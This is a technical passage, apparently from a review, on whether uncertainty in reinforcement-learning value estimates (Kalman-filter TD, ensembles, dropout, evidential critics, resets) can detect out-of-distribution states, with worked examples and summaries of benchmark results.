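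In the three-state chain, suppose each value has an independent prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is negligible. The records of leaving $s_1$ and $s_2$ imply that the value at $s_1$ is 0.9 times the value at $s_2$, which is 0.9 times the value at $s_3$. With these two records, all estimates remain 0 and the variance at $s_1$ falls to 0.27. Further copies of them change nothing. The record of leaving $s_3$ with a reward of 1 then moves all three estimates at once, to 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Bootstrapped learning needed three sweeps to reach these values.

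The prior still affects the variance at $s_3$, which drops from 1 to 0.41 before the last reward is recorded. Under the prior, the three values are separate and probably near 0, so learning that they are linked makes a large value at $s_3$ less plausible. A detector based on this variance would rate $s_3$ as more familiar, although the agent has never left that state.

The filter also solves the example with one weight $w$, where a lagged copy made the estimates grow forever. There the transition gives $0 = w - 0.9 \times 2w = -0.8w$. If $w$ starts at 1 with variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.01, one update brings $w$ to about 0.02.

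Using a Kalman filter is not enough to get these results. An earlier filter by Choi and Van Roy uses $r + \gamma\hat V(s')$ as its observation, a bootstrapped target that moves because it is computed from the previous estimate.

### Random transitions and the price of the fix

When the next state is random, the noise $n_i$ also includes the randomness of the transition, and the filter becomes biased. Suppose a hallway leads to room A or room B with equal probability and no reward. Leaving A always earns 1, leaving B always earns 0, and there is no discounting. The true values are 0.5 for the hallway, 1 for A and 0 for B. But each time the agent steps from the hallway into a room, the filter pulls its estimates for the two towards each other. With equal noise variances and plenty of data, it converges to 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Its variance also shrinks towards zero, so it assigns almost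 no uncertainty to these wrong values, even though the reward for leaving each room never varies.

Geist and Pietquin remove this bias with a noise model that Engel and colleagues introduced. The return from a state equals its value plus some luck, $\Delta V$. The noise in the reward equation is then

$$n_i = \Delta V(s_i) - \gamma\,\Delta V(s_{i+1})$$

The luck at $s_{i+1}$ also appears, with the opposite sign, in the next transition's noise, so consecutive errors are correlated. The extended filter, XKTD, tracks this correlation by adding two entries to the hidden vector. Geist and Pietquin prove that, for Gaussian noise and priors, its estimate is the best fit to the Monte Carlo returns, apart from a pull towards the prior.

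The correction loses one of the main advantages of bootstrapping. Each update depends on earlier temporal-difference errors as well as the current one, and if another policy collected the data, that policy's later actions distort the result. This is why there is no extended version for Q-learning. The model also treats random variation in the returns from different states as independent, which Geist and Pietquin call a very strong assumption, since one random transition usually affects several returns.

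One test of tracking used a chain of 13 states in which the agent moves one or two places at random. All rewards were multiplied by ten after 70 of the 140 episodes. In results averaged over 300 runs, Engel's method and a standard least-squares method failed to follow the change. The plain Kalman version followed it with a bias, and XKTD followed it without one.

A separate experiment examined uncertainty in a simple maze. The standard deviation of the values was lower in the middle, where the agent went most often, and lower near the exit than near the start, where the values depend on more of what comes later. Value uncertainty should follow this pattern. But the process noise in the maze was zero, and the tracking test measured only the error of the estimates, so neither experiment shows whether the uncertainty is right while the values are changing.

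The matrix $P$ limits the method to small models. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. For nonlinear value functions with $p$ parameters, the filter also evaluates $2p+1$ versions of the function at every step. These evaluations let it handle the maximum in Q-learning, as long as transitions are deterministic. On a pole-balancing task, choosing uncertain actions more often cut the training needed to balance the pole for 1,500 steps from about 50 episodes to 25.

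Arnaoutis, Lutters and Rosić (2026), in *Generalized Kalman Filter based Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, start from a more general principle: the best estimate of an unknown value is the function of the data with the lowest mean squared error. If that function must be linear, the result is the classical Kalman filter. They also allow nonlinear functions and non-Gaussian distributions, which they represent with polynomials or an ensemble of samples. They report accurate values and uncertainties on two simulated physical systems, a mass on a damped spring and heat flow in a closed cavity. Neither system resembles the settings where researchers most need OOD detection, which involve camera images and large networks.

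### How much drift to assume

A filter for a single number shows what process noise does. Suppose every observation equals the true value plus noise of variance 1. If the filter assumes that the value never changes, 100 observations reduce its variance to about 0.01, and the variance keeps falling towards zero. If it assumes a drift of variance 0.01 per step, its variance $p$ levels off where each observation removes as much uncertainty as the drift adds:

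$$p = \frac{p + 0.01}{p + 0.01 + 1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.095$$

Each new observation then gets a weight of about 9.5%, and the influence of old ones halves every seven observations.

If the true value jumps by 10 after the hundredth observation, the filter without drift is still off by 8.3 on average twenty observations later, and its estimated standard deviation is only 0.09. The filter with drift is off by 1.4, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.31. Forgetting makes the estimate much more accurate and the uncertainty less misleading, but the error is still more than four standard deviations.

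The variance doesn't react to the jump, because in a linear filter it depends on the assumed noise and on which transitions the agent has recorded, not on the size of the prediction errors. But the first observation after the jump lies about 9.5 standard deviations from its prediction, so a system that must detect sudden changes should monitor prediction errors as well as the variance.

Even when the value function changes slowly, the filter's variance is correct only if the assumed drift is correct. The table shows the long-run error of a filter that assumes a drift variance of 0.01.

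| True drift variance | Variance according to the filter | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.50 |

Geist and Pietquin call the choice of process noise an open question and set their parameters by trial and error. The rate of drift is especially hard to know when the drift comes from the learner's own improving policy, because the value function can change quickly early in training and slowly later.

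The form of the process noise also determines what happens to states the agent stops visiting. Suppose a table has separate entries for two states, one with a variance of 0.01 and another, which the agent has never visited, with a variance of 1. The agent then makes 1,000 updates elsewhere. If the process noise adds 0.01 to every variance at each update, the two variances become 10.01 and 11, so the earlier experience makes little difference. In their tracking test, Geist and Pietquin instead made the process noise 1% of the current covariance. The two variances would then grow to about 210 and 21,000. Their ranking would stay the same, so an AUROC for these two states would not change, but any fixed alarm threshold would soon flag both.

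Successor Uncertainties discounts old data for a different reason: its features change during training, so a feature vector stored early on no longer describes what the same state looks like to the current network. Janz and colleagues multiply the contribution of a data point by a factor $\zeta$ below 1 at every step:

$$\Sigma_w = \Big(\zeta^N\theta^{-1} I + \beta^{-1}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\zeta^{N-i}\phi_i\phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

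Here $\theta$ is the prior variance of the reward weights, $\beta$ is the variance of the reward noise, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A Kalman filter makes the same calculation when its process noise is a constant fraction $\eta$ of its covariance, with $\zeta = 1/(1+\eta)$. With $\zeta = 0.99$, a data point loses half its weight in 69 steps. Because the prior decays too, uncertainty about a feature that never occurs grows without limit.

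The decay limits how long outdated features affect the score, but it also discards good evidence, so the uncertainty about a common feature can't fall to zero even after the network's features stop changing. The decay doesn't correct the successor features either, which the network learns separately by bootstrapping.

### Networks that stop following

A filter with process noise keeps responding to new data however long it runs, but a neural network may lose plasticity and fit new targets worse, as in the experiments by Farebrother and colleagues. *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2025) cites a dozen studies that report this problem, sometimes called capacity loss, in networks trained on changing tasks or data.

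One symptom is the *dormant neuron*, a unit whose average activation is tiny compared with the rest of its layer (below 5% of the layer's average, in Diaz-Bone and colleagues' definition). In a ReLU network, a unit that outputs zero for every input also passes no training signal to its incoming weights, so ordinary training on those inputs can't revive it.

Loss of plasticity could make an uncertainty score too high or too low. A predictor that can no longer learn to copy a fixed random network keeps a large error in states the agent has visited often. An ensemble whose members have lost most of their active units may produce nearly constant outputs, which can agree even on unfamiliar inputs. A network that has learned a high variance for a corridor may keep predicting it after the agent has explored the area beyond.

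The usual treatment is a reset. The partial resets in DEVOTE, called *soft resets*, mix the old weights with a new random draw $\theta_{\text{new}}$:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-u)\,\theta + u\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

In the U-shaped maze, Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared reset strengths $u$ of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They applied a reset every 50,000 steps, or about 80 times in four million steps, and ran five seeds per setting. Stronger resets led the agent to visit more of the maze. In snapshots of individual runs, agents with and without resets had both explored the area around the start after 250,000 steps. After 500,000, the agent with half-strength resets had spread into the other corridor, while the one without resets had not.

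Dormant neurons explain only part of this. With a moderate reset strength, almost none remained, but the agent still explored too little. The researchers also counted them in the exploration policy, not in the network that carries uncertainty back from later states. When Diaz-Bone and colleagues removed one component of DEVOTE at a time, resets mattered most in a spiral maze, where the unexplored area keeps moving, and less for a simulated running robot.

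These results concern how much of an environment the agent reaches. The reset experiment didn't measure whether the uncertainty scores separated familiar from unfamiliar states or matched the error in the values.

### An evidential critic under changing dynamics

Akgül and colleagues try to preserve plasticity through the uncertainty estimate itself. Their method, EPPO, modifies PPO by giving it an *evidential* value network, which predicts a distribution in a single pass. For each state $s$, the network outputs four numbers: a mean $\omega$ and three parameters $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that describe the spread. The variance of the value then has two parts:

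$$\underbrace{\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

With $\nu = 4$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 8$, the aleatoric uncertainty is 4 and the epistemic uncertainty is 1. The hypothesis behind EPPO is that a change in the environment makes the network less certain, which increases its training loss and keeps it learning. EPPO also adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the estimated advantage of each action, so that the policy explores where the outcome is uncertain.

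They tested it on two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged "cheetah". In one set of tasks, the friction of the floor changed every 500,000 steps, through 15 levels. In the other, selected joints lost a quarter of their strength at each change until they were paralyzed, and then recovered. The table shows the average return over all of training, with 15 runs per task. PFO is an earlier variant of PPO that limits how quickly the network's features change. The two bonuses combine the uncertainties of successive states in different ways.

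| Method | Changing friction | Changing joint strength |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,406 | 2,133 |
| PFO | 2,279 | 2,184 |
| EPPO without exploration bonus | 2,658 | 2,643 |
| EPPO, correlated bonus | 2,962 | 2,781 |
| EPPO, independent bonus | 2,908 | 2,828 |

The evidential network alone improved on PPO by 10% and 24%, and adding the better bonus in each column raised the gains to 23% and 33%. But when both back legs of the ant weakened, the bonus lowered the return from 2,203 to about 2,100.

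Akgül and colleagues read the higher returns as a sign that the network kept its plasticity, but say they did not investigate whether its uncertainties are calibrated. There is reason to doubt that they are, because the four outputs depend only on the state and the network's weights. When the floor becomes slippery, the network gives the same uncertainty as before to postures the robot has often been in, until training on new returns changes the weights. The uncertainty can rise immediately only if the slippery floor puts the robot into unusual postures.

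The split into two kinds of uncertainty is also poorly determined. For a given $\omega$ and $\alpha$, the likelihood of the training targets depends only on $\beta(1 + 1/\nu)$. Changing the example to $\nu = 1$ and $\beta = 5$ keeps this value at 10, so the network fits the data equally well, but the aleatoric and epistemic parts change from 4 and 1 to 2.5 each. Only the method's prior on the four outputs favors one split over the other, and the prior's strength is one of the settings EPPO is sensitive to. The exploration bonus avoids this problem by using the total variance, but a detector that did the same would also flag familiar situations with random outcomes.

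### What a reset does to an uncertainty estimate

Process noise raises a filter's uncertainty without changing its estimate. Resetting a network changes both, and the effect on the uncertainty depends on which network is reset.

A reset can immediately cause a false alarm in an ensemble. Suppose two learners with complete data for the chain both value $s_1$ at 0.81. A half-strength reset moves one estimate halfway to a random value of 1 and the other halfway to −1, giving 0.905 and −0.095. Their disagreement rises from 0 to 0.5, although neither the data nor the environment has changed. If the reset also affects the other two states, removing the disagreement takes three sweeps.

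Repeated soft resets can have the opposite effect on unfamiliar inputs, where disagreement comes from the random starting weights. If a weight that training never touches has a starting variance of 1, averaging it with a new independent draw reduces the variance to 0.5, and further half-strength resets bring it down toward a third. The members would then tend to disagree less about unfamiliar inputs than they did at the start, even though the agent has collected no data there. A full reset, with $u = 1$, restores the original spread but erases everything the network has learned.

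DEVOTE avoids much of this damage because it resets only the exploration policy and the residual network, which carries novelty back to earlier states. It leaves the corrector and the fixed random function unchanged, so an unfamiliar state keeps its own novelty score. In the chain without a record of leaving $s_3$, an uncancelled amount of 2 at $s_3$ should contribute 1.62 at $s_1$. If the new random network outputs zero, a half-strength reset cuts this contribution to 0.81, which takes two sweeps to recover. Until then, $s_1$ looks safer than it is, whereas the ensemble's scores in familiar states are too high after a reset.

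An exploring agent can tolerate such errors because it keeps training and can try again in the next episode, but a detector with a fixed alarm threshold can't. After each reset, its operators would have to wait for the scores to settle and then set the threshold again. Diaz-Bone and colleagues did not measure how long the scores take to settle.

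## What out-of-distribution means for an agent, and how well value uncertainty detects it

We can only call an alarm false if we know which situations should trigger one. For a classifier, these are inputs unlike its training set. But an agent gathers its data while it learns, and its actions help determine what it encounters next, so OOD can be defined in several ways that give different answers even in ordinary cases.

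### Four hard cases

Imagine a robot that delivers mail in an office building.

- Its policy used to take the west corridor but now takes the east one, and the robot hasn't been in the west corridor for months.
- In the lobby, which it has crossed thousands of times, it drives backwards for the first time.
- Someone has waxed the floor. The camera images look the same as always, but the wheels slip.
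- Someone has moved the desks. The robot has never encountered this arrangement, but it delivers the mail without trouble.

Sedlmeier and colleagues define OOD by the training data, so a state-action pair is familiar if the agent trained on a transition that starts with it. In *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) argue that the definition should depend on the algorithm. An offline agent trains on its whole dataset repeatedly, so all of it stays familiar. An agent with a large replay buffer also keeps training on states that its policy has abandoned. PPO trains only on recent data from the current policy, and its networks can forget the rest. Bykovets and colleagues therefore count only states near the current policy's trajectories as familiar to a PPO agent.

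*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) defines OOD as a change in the transition probabilities. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, change the environment in many ways and keep the versions where the trained agent fails. The table applies the four definitions to the robot.

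| Situation | Pairs in the training data | States the policy visits now | Transition probabilities | Failure of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned corridor | Familiar | OOD | Familiar | OOD if it gets stuck |
| Driving backwards in the lobby | OOD | Familiar | Familiar | OOD if it crashes |
| Waxed floor | Familiar | Familiar | OOD | OOD if it loses control |
| Rearranged desks | OOD | OOD | Familiar | Familiar |

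Value uncertainty can't detect out-of-distribution cases under all four definitions. On the waxed floor, the value network receives the same image and action as before, so its uncertainty score can't change until slipping has brought the robot into unusual positions. PPO's usual value network can't detect driving backwards, because it estimates the value of a state and has no input for the action. A network that estimates $Q(s,a)$ could flag the action, but a detector that checks only the action with the highest estimate will rarely check one the agent has never tried.

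A detector should flag the rearranged desks if its purpose is to report novelty, but not if its purpose is to predict failure. Charpentier and colleagues treat this as a trade-off. They argue that no agent can generalize to every environment, so its uncertainty should be high in the environments where it fails to generalize.

### The argument for value uncertainty

Sedlmeier and colleagues give the clearest argument for using a value network as a detector. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data, so it should be high where data are sparse. Training reduces it for the pairs $\mathbb{I}$ that the agent has trained on and leaves it unreduced for the other pairs $\mathbb{O}$. Therefore

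$$U_Q(\mathbb{O}) > U_Q(\mathbb{I})$$

where $U_Q$ is the epistemic uncertainty of the value estimate. A detector then only needs a threshold between the two.

The premise about sparse data goes back to a conjecture that Bishop made in 1994. Qazaz's 1996 thesis supported it for generalized linear regression and multi-layer networks, finding that epistemic uncertainty is approximately inversely proportional to the density $p(x)$ of the training inputs:

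$$\sigma_{\text{epis}}(x) \propto \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

In a table with a separate entry for each input, the variance of an entry is inversely proportional to its number of observations. With noise of variance 1, it is 0.1 after 10 observations and 0.01 after 100. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) tested this relation on images whose exact density was known and found that it held approximately for a Bayesian neural network.

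A model can be more certain where it has no data than where it has plenty. Suppose we fit a straight line to 50 data points at $x=-1$ and 50 at $x=1$, with noise of variance 1. The variance of the fitted line is $(1+x^2)/100$, which is 0.02 at the data and 0.01 at $x=0$, so the model is most certain in the middle of the gap. *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) explains that the uncertainty of Bayesian linear regression follows a Gaussian distribution fitted to the inputs, which in this example peaks at zero. Whether uncertainty is higher away from the data therefore depends on how well the model's features separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) treats higher uncertainty on OOD inputs and lower uncertainty after more training data as expectations that experiments have to check.

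Even a correct relation between uncertainty and data density would describe only regression on fixed labels. In reinforcement learning, uncertainty about a learned value can be high for a state-action pair the agent has recorded many times, and when targets are shared, it can vanish before the value is correct.

The premise that uncertainty stays high in unfamiliar states is also doubtful, because a network can give an unfamiliar state the same features as a familiar one.

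There is also a gap in the logic. A reduction in uncertainty at familiar pairs doesn't place them below the unfamiliar ones unless they started at a similar level. If a familiar pair starts at 4 and an unfamiliar one at 1, halving the familiar pair's uncertainty still leaves it twice as high. Charpentier and colleagues accordingly list the two properties separately among four requirements for an agent's uncertainty:

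- Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in the same environment.
- Exploring by sampling from epistemic uncertainty should teach the agent faster than sampling from aleatoric uncertainty.
- After training, epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the training environment.
- An agent that samples its actions from epistemic uncertainty should generalize better than one that samples from aleatoric uncertainty.

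### The first tests, 2019 and 2020

In 2019, Sedlmeier and colleagues tested the idea on a 12-by-4 grid with a wall down the middle. During training, the agent started at a random position in the left half and had to reach a randomly placed goal in the right half. The OOD test swapped the two sides. The researchers compared dropout with an ensemble of ten output heads on two shared hidden layers of 64 units each. Each head trained on a random fifth of the transitions. They measured the average uncertainty of the chosen actions over 10,000 training episodes and averaged 30 evaluation runs at each point.

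As expected, the ensemble's uncertainty fell in the training environment and was always higher in the mirrored one. With dropout, uncertainty in the training environment sometimes rose. Dropout's uncertainty was often higher in the mirrored environment in early episodes, but the order reversed later in training. A detector based on dropout could therefore have worked at one checkpoint and flagged the training environment instead of the mirrored one at another.

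The 2020 follow-up introduced a framework called UBOOD and varied the difficulty in steps. In the training layout, the agent started in columns 0 to 4 and the goal lay in columns 7 to 11. Seven test layouts moved the starting range right and the goal range left, one column at a time, until the two had swapped places. Sedlmeier and colleagues also modified LunarLander, a simulation in which the agent must land a spacecraft. The landing pad was in the upper left during training, and five test versions moved it step by step towards the lower right.

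They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of OOD samples that the detector catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{correct alarms}}{2\times\text{correct alarms} + \text{false alarms} + \text{missed outsiders}}$$

| Environment | Ensembles | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.674 to 0.958 | 0.020 to 0.738 |
| LunarLander | up to 0.903 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

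The ensembles' scores generally rose with the size of the shift, while dropout's scores had no apparent relation to it. The best LunarLander result came from heads with fixed random prior functions, at the largest shift. In the grid world, the ensemble's uncertainty also rose as the agent's return fell, but dropout's uncertainty decreased sharply between two layouts even though the return fell.

These F1 scores are harder to interpret than an AUROC. If familiar and OOD samples are equally common, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The ensembles' lowest grid-world score, 0.674, is barely above that. If the shifted layouts produced twice as many samples, for example because the agent wanders for longer in them, flagging everything would score 0.8. Dropout's F1 of 0.020 would mean, with equal classes, that it caught only 1% or 2% of the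 OOD samples.

The labels are also imperfect, because the test counts every sample from a shifted environment as OOD, even when the episode begins with a combination of columns that occurs in training. The smallest shift starts the agent in columns 1 to 5 and puts the goal in columns 6 to 10. If the environment draws columns uniformly and the wall doesn't interfere, 64% of these episodes begin with a combination seen in training. A detector that flagged exactly the new combinations would catch only 36% of the samples labelled OOD and score 0.53. The overlap falls to 36%, 16%, 4% and 0% for the next four shifts, so part of the rise in the ensembles' scores may reflect more accurate labels.

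Sedlmeier and colleagues described the setting as having "non-stationary regression targets", but neither study includes a control with fixed targets. Such a control could train new ensembles and dropout networks on the same states, using the final value estimates as labels, and repeat the detection test. If dropout still failed, moving targets couldn't be the main reason. That outcome is plausible, since the spread of dropout predictions may not shrink with more data even in ordinary regression. Both environments were also deterministic, so the tests don't show whether the methods can distinguish epistemic uncertainty from randomness in the environment.

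*Beyond Penalization* (2026), a paper on offline reinforcement learning, estimates value uncertainty with fixed targets in a small example. The reward is the negative distance to a target state, and the true values can be computed in advance. Five networks and a dropout network learn these values as fixed labels, and the spread of their predictions serves as the uncertainty. The paper doesn't train a matching set of networks on bootstrapped targets, so the example doesn't show how moving targets affect the uncertainty.

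### Where to put the threshold

UBOOD flags a sample if its uncertainty exceeds the average over the training samples by more than one standard deviation:

$$c = \overline{U_Q} + \sigma(U_Q)$$

If the familiar scores follow a normal distribution, about 16% of them lie above this threshold. If the test also has equal numbers of familiar and OOD samples and the detector flags every OOD sample, F1 is $2/(2+0.16) \approx 0.93$. The best grid-world F1 is higher, at 0.958, so in that test either fewer than 16% of the familiar samples exceeded the threshold or OOD samples outnumbered familiar ones.

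Even with an F1 of 0.93, a false-alarm rate of 16% means about 16 false alarms in a familiar episode of 100 steps. An operator who had to take over at each alarm would soon switch the detector off. Setting the threshold at two standard deviations would reduce the rate to about 2%, but the detector would then miss out-of-distribution samples with moderate scores. The networks have already fitted the training samples used to measure familiar uncertainty, so new samples from the same environment may score higher and cause more false alarms.

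UBOOD recomputes the threshold during training. A frozen threshold can fail even if the scores still separate familiar from unfamiliar states perfectly. Value estimates can grow a great deal as the agent learns, and if all members' estimates double, their variance quadruples. In the table, the scores start out normally distributed, given as mean ± standard deviation, and the threshold is frozen at 1.2.

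| Moment | Familiar scores | OOD scores | Familiar samples flagged | OOD samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set | 1 ± 0.2 | 2 ± 0.2 | 16% | Nearly all |
| Values have doubled | 4 ± 0.8 | 8 ± 0.8 | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Values have halved | 0.25 ± 0.05 | 0.5 ± 0.05 | Almost none | Almost none |

The AUROC is above 0.999 in all three rows, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a threshold from one checkpoint will work at the next. The change of scale can be large. In Sedlmeier and colleagues' published paper, the plots of average uncertainty over training have an axis from 0.001 to 0.1 for the ensemble and from 0.0001 to 100 for dropout.

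Recomputing the threshold solves the problem of scale. In the row with doubled values, the threshold would move to 4.8 and again flag 16% of the familiar samples. But a recomputed threshold always flags roughly that share, even when the scores are poor. If unfamiliar states received lower uncertainty scores than familiar ones, as they did with dropout, the detector would miss most of them while its alarm rate in the training environment looked normal.

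Once an agent stops learning, its value function is fixed and this kind of drift ends. But Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a detector's score often rises over a normal episode. If a fault begins at step 167 of 500 and researchers compare scores from before and after that step, the ordinary rise looks like a successful detection.

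When the later part of normal episodes was labeled faulty, eight of fifteen detectors appeared to detect the nonexistent fault. *Matched-time* evaluation addresses this problem by comparing the same step in each episode, such as step 300 of a faulty episode and step 300 of a normal episode with the same random seed. For one detector in an earlier benchmark, it reduced the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

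Value uncertainty also drifts because it depends on how much of the uncertain future is left. In the three-state chain with a single record of the last transition, the variance rises from 0.67 to 1 as the agent approaches the end. Bykovets and colleagues saw a similar effect in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Value uncertainty was high at the start of an episode, when the robot appears in the air and its actions make little difference until it lands.

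*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) sets most thresholds at a high percentile of the scores on normal episodes. Mittag and colleagues use the 95th percentile on a separate set of normal episodes, so they don't have to assume that the scores are Gaussian or set the threshold on samples the detector has already fitted, which would give it an advantage. In their own method, they also subtract the normal score for each time step, and a value-based detector could do the same. Even with this correction, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 50 flagged steps in a normal episode of 1,000 steps.

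### Benchmarks from 2021 and 2022

Three other studies tested value uncertainty before 2025. They used small networks and older algorithms, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the results depend on the test.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro trained agents on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Pendulum (swinging up a pole) and the video game Pong. They changed physical quantities such as gravity by factors of up to ten in CartPole and twenty in Pendulum, and corrupted Pong's images with noise, blur or coarse pixels. Besides ensembles and dropout they tried DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of whole units. Their main tables report the best of five trials for the physical tasks, while an appendix gives every trial:

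| Task and change | Method | Best AUROC | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole four times as long | Ensemble | 0.993 | 0.883 |
| CartPole, pole four times as long | DropConnect | 0.987 | 0.880 |
| CartPole, a quarter of the force | Dropout | 0.780 | 0.712 |
| Pendulum, five times the gravity | Dropout | 0.727 | 0.661 |
| Pendulum, a tenth of the pole length | Ensemble | 0.619 | about 0.60 |

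They conclude that ensembles detect best overall. On CartPole, however, they mostly report different environment changes for different methods. The only change reported for both the ensemble and DropConnect is the longer pole, where their means are nearly equal. In Pong, the ensemble was clearly better on blurred images, with best scores of up to 0.910 against 0.707, but DropConnect scored higher at four of the eleven corruption levels. The benchmark keeps only environments in which the agent fails, so it can't measure false alarms in new environments that the agent handles well.

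Charpentier and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about ensembles. They added four uncertainty methods to a deep Q-network and trained it on CartPole, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) and LunarLander with five random seeds. For the OOD test, they replaced every state with random noise. Across 20 checkpoints saved during training, dropout and ensembles detected the noise poorly, while the other two methods detected it very well.

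Both successful methods measure how far a state lies from the training data in the network's learned features. *Deep kernel learning* puts a Gaussian process on top of those features. *PostNet* estimates their density and converts it into a number $n$ of imaginary observations, which it weighs against one observation from a prior:

$$\text{prediction} = \frac{1\times\text{prior} + n\times\text{learned value}}{1+n}$$

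With a prior of 0 and a learned value of 50, the prediction is 49.5 for a familiar state with $n=99$ and about 0.5 for an unfamiliar one with $n=0.01$. PostNet thus builds the link between density and uncertainty into the network rather than relying on training to produce it. It was the only method whose epistemic uncertainty fell during training. Deep kernel learning detected the noise even though its epistemic uncertainty did not fall, which confirms that the two requirements are separate.

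Pure noise is an easy test, since no real sensor reading would resemble it. Charpentier and colleagues also perturbed the states, actions and transitions with varying strength. Both methods assigned higher uncertainty to most of these perturbations, but perturbed actions were the hardest to detect. This fits the waxed floor example, because the value network's inputs look normal at first if the environment executes a different action from the one the agent chose.

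The conflicting results on ensembles have several possible explanations. Sedlmeier and colleagues used valid game states and ten heads on shared layers, while Charpentier and colleagues used noise and separately trained networks. The training data and settings also differed. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

Bykovets and colleagues studied PPO, whose value network usually has partly bootstrapped targets. They scored each state by the standard deviation of four value estimates. They tested an ensemble, dropout and *Masksembles*, which applies a small fixed set of masks to one network to produce different but overlapping subnetworks. For simulated robots, they created OOD states by changing the physics and letting the agent act for 100 steps. For Atari games, they took frames from advanced levels that the agent had never reached. The table gives the AUROC of value uncertainty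 and the average return of the trained agents.

| Environment | Masksembles | Dropout | Ensemble | Return, ordinary PPO | Return, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 3,057 | 713 |
| Ant | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 5,190 | 989 |
| Walker2d | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 2,959 | 129 |
| Swimmer | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 179 | 26 |
| Seaquest | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 3,899 | 123 |
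| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 2,405 | 210 |
| Berzerk | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 584 | 260 |
| Space Invaders | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 866 | 270 |

The ensemble's 0.17 on Ant means that the familiar state had the higher uncertainty in 83% of comparisons, so using its uncertainty to detect unfamiliar states would have been worse than guessing. Its 0.97 on Walker2d is also poor evidence of how well it detects them, because the policy had collapsed and the familiar data consisted of nearly identical movements, so almost anything else would have stood out.

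The collapse probably happened because all four networks trained on shared data, while PPO requires each policy to learn from its own recent behavior. Bykovets and colleagues suspect that differences between the policies kept them from converging. Lin and colleagues later found a similar drop in performance among ensemble members that learn from one another's experience. Detection depends on diverse members, but diversity makes the shared data less suitable for each of them. Masksembles reduces this conflict by letting its subnetworks overlap, though its agents still got less reward than ordinary PPO in seven of the eight environments.

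Detection also depended on how Bykovets and colleagues created the OOD states. In a separate search over 190 configurations per method and environment, they added noise to the observations. Ensembles could then reach good detection scores, although their policies remained weak. The researchers conclude that noise produces states that are more obviously out of distribution than those produced by changed physics.

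### Tests since 2025

More recent work has tested value networks under changes that could occur in a real deployment. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) train robots in simulation and use the variance of an ensemble of value networks to decide whether a policy is ready for the real world. They define OOD by physical parameters, so a robot's weight is in-distribution if it falls within the range of weights simulated in training.

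Their method, UARL, uses two datasets, one from the environments that should count as familiar and another from environments with a wider range of parameters. Each network $Q_i$ learns its usual bootstrapped target $y_i$ on the familiar data. On the other data, it pays a penalty for matching the target:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(Q_i - y_i)^2}{2\delta^2}\right)$$

With their setting of $\delta = 0.01$, the penalty is 1 if the estimate equals the target and about 0.01 if it is off by 0.03. The penalty makes each network miss its own target, but it doesn't directly make the networks disagree. Two networks with the same target could both exceed it by 0.03 and agree exactly. In practice, random starting weights can lead one network to overshoot the target and the other to undershoot it.

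Danesh and colleagues compared UARL with other ensemble methods on Ant while they widened the range of familiar body weights, first to five times the normal weight and then to ten. After the first round of further training, EDAC separated familiar from OOD episodes well, but after the next it rarely did. DARL separated them only in the initial offline phase, and PBRL and RORL did not distinguish the two. UARL, added to the offline algorithm AWAC, separated them in every round.

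This is some of the most direct evidence that a value-based detector can work at one point in training and fail at another. It doesn't show that moving targets are the reason, because the training data, the policy and the definition of "familiar" all changed between rounds. UARL also had an advantage in this test because it had trained on examples of unusual body weights, and the out-of-distribution examples differed in body weight too. The result therefore supports using UARL for anticipated kinds of change more than for unexpected ones.

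The theory behind the method claims that any change in the physics forces a proportional change in the true values, which the ensemble's variance will then reveal. The proof derives a minimum change from an inequality that gives only a maximum. Repainting a robot, for instance, changes a parameter without changing any value. Even if the true values do change, the trained networks don't know it. Their average squared error splits into two parts:

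$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[(Q_i - Q^*)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - Q^*)^2$$

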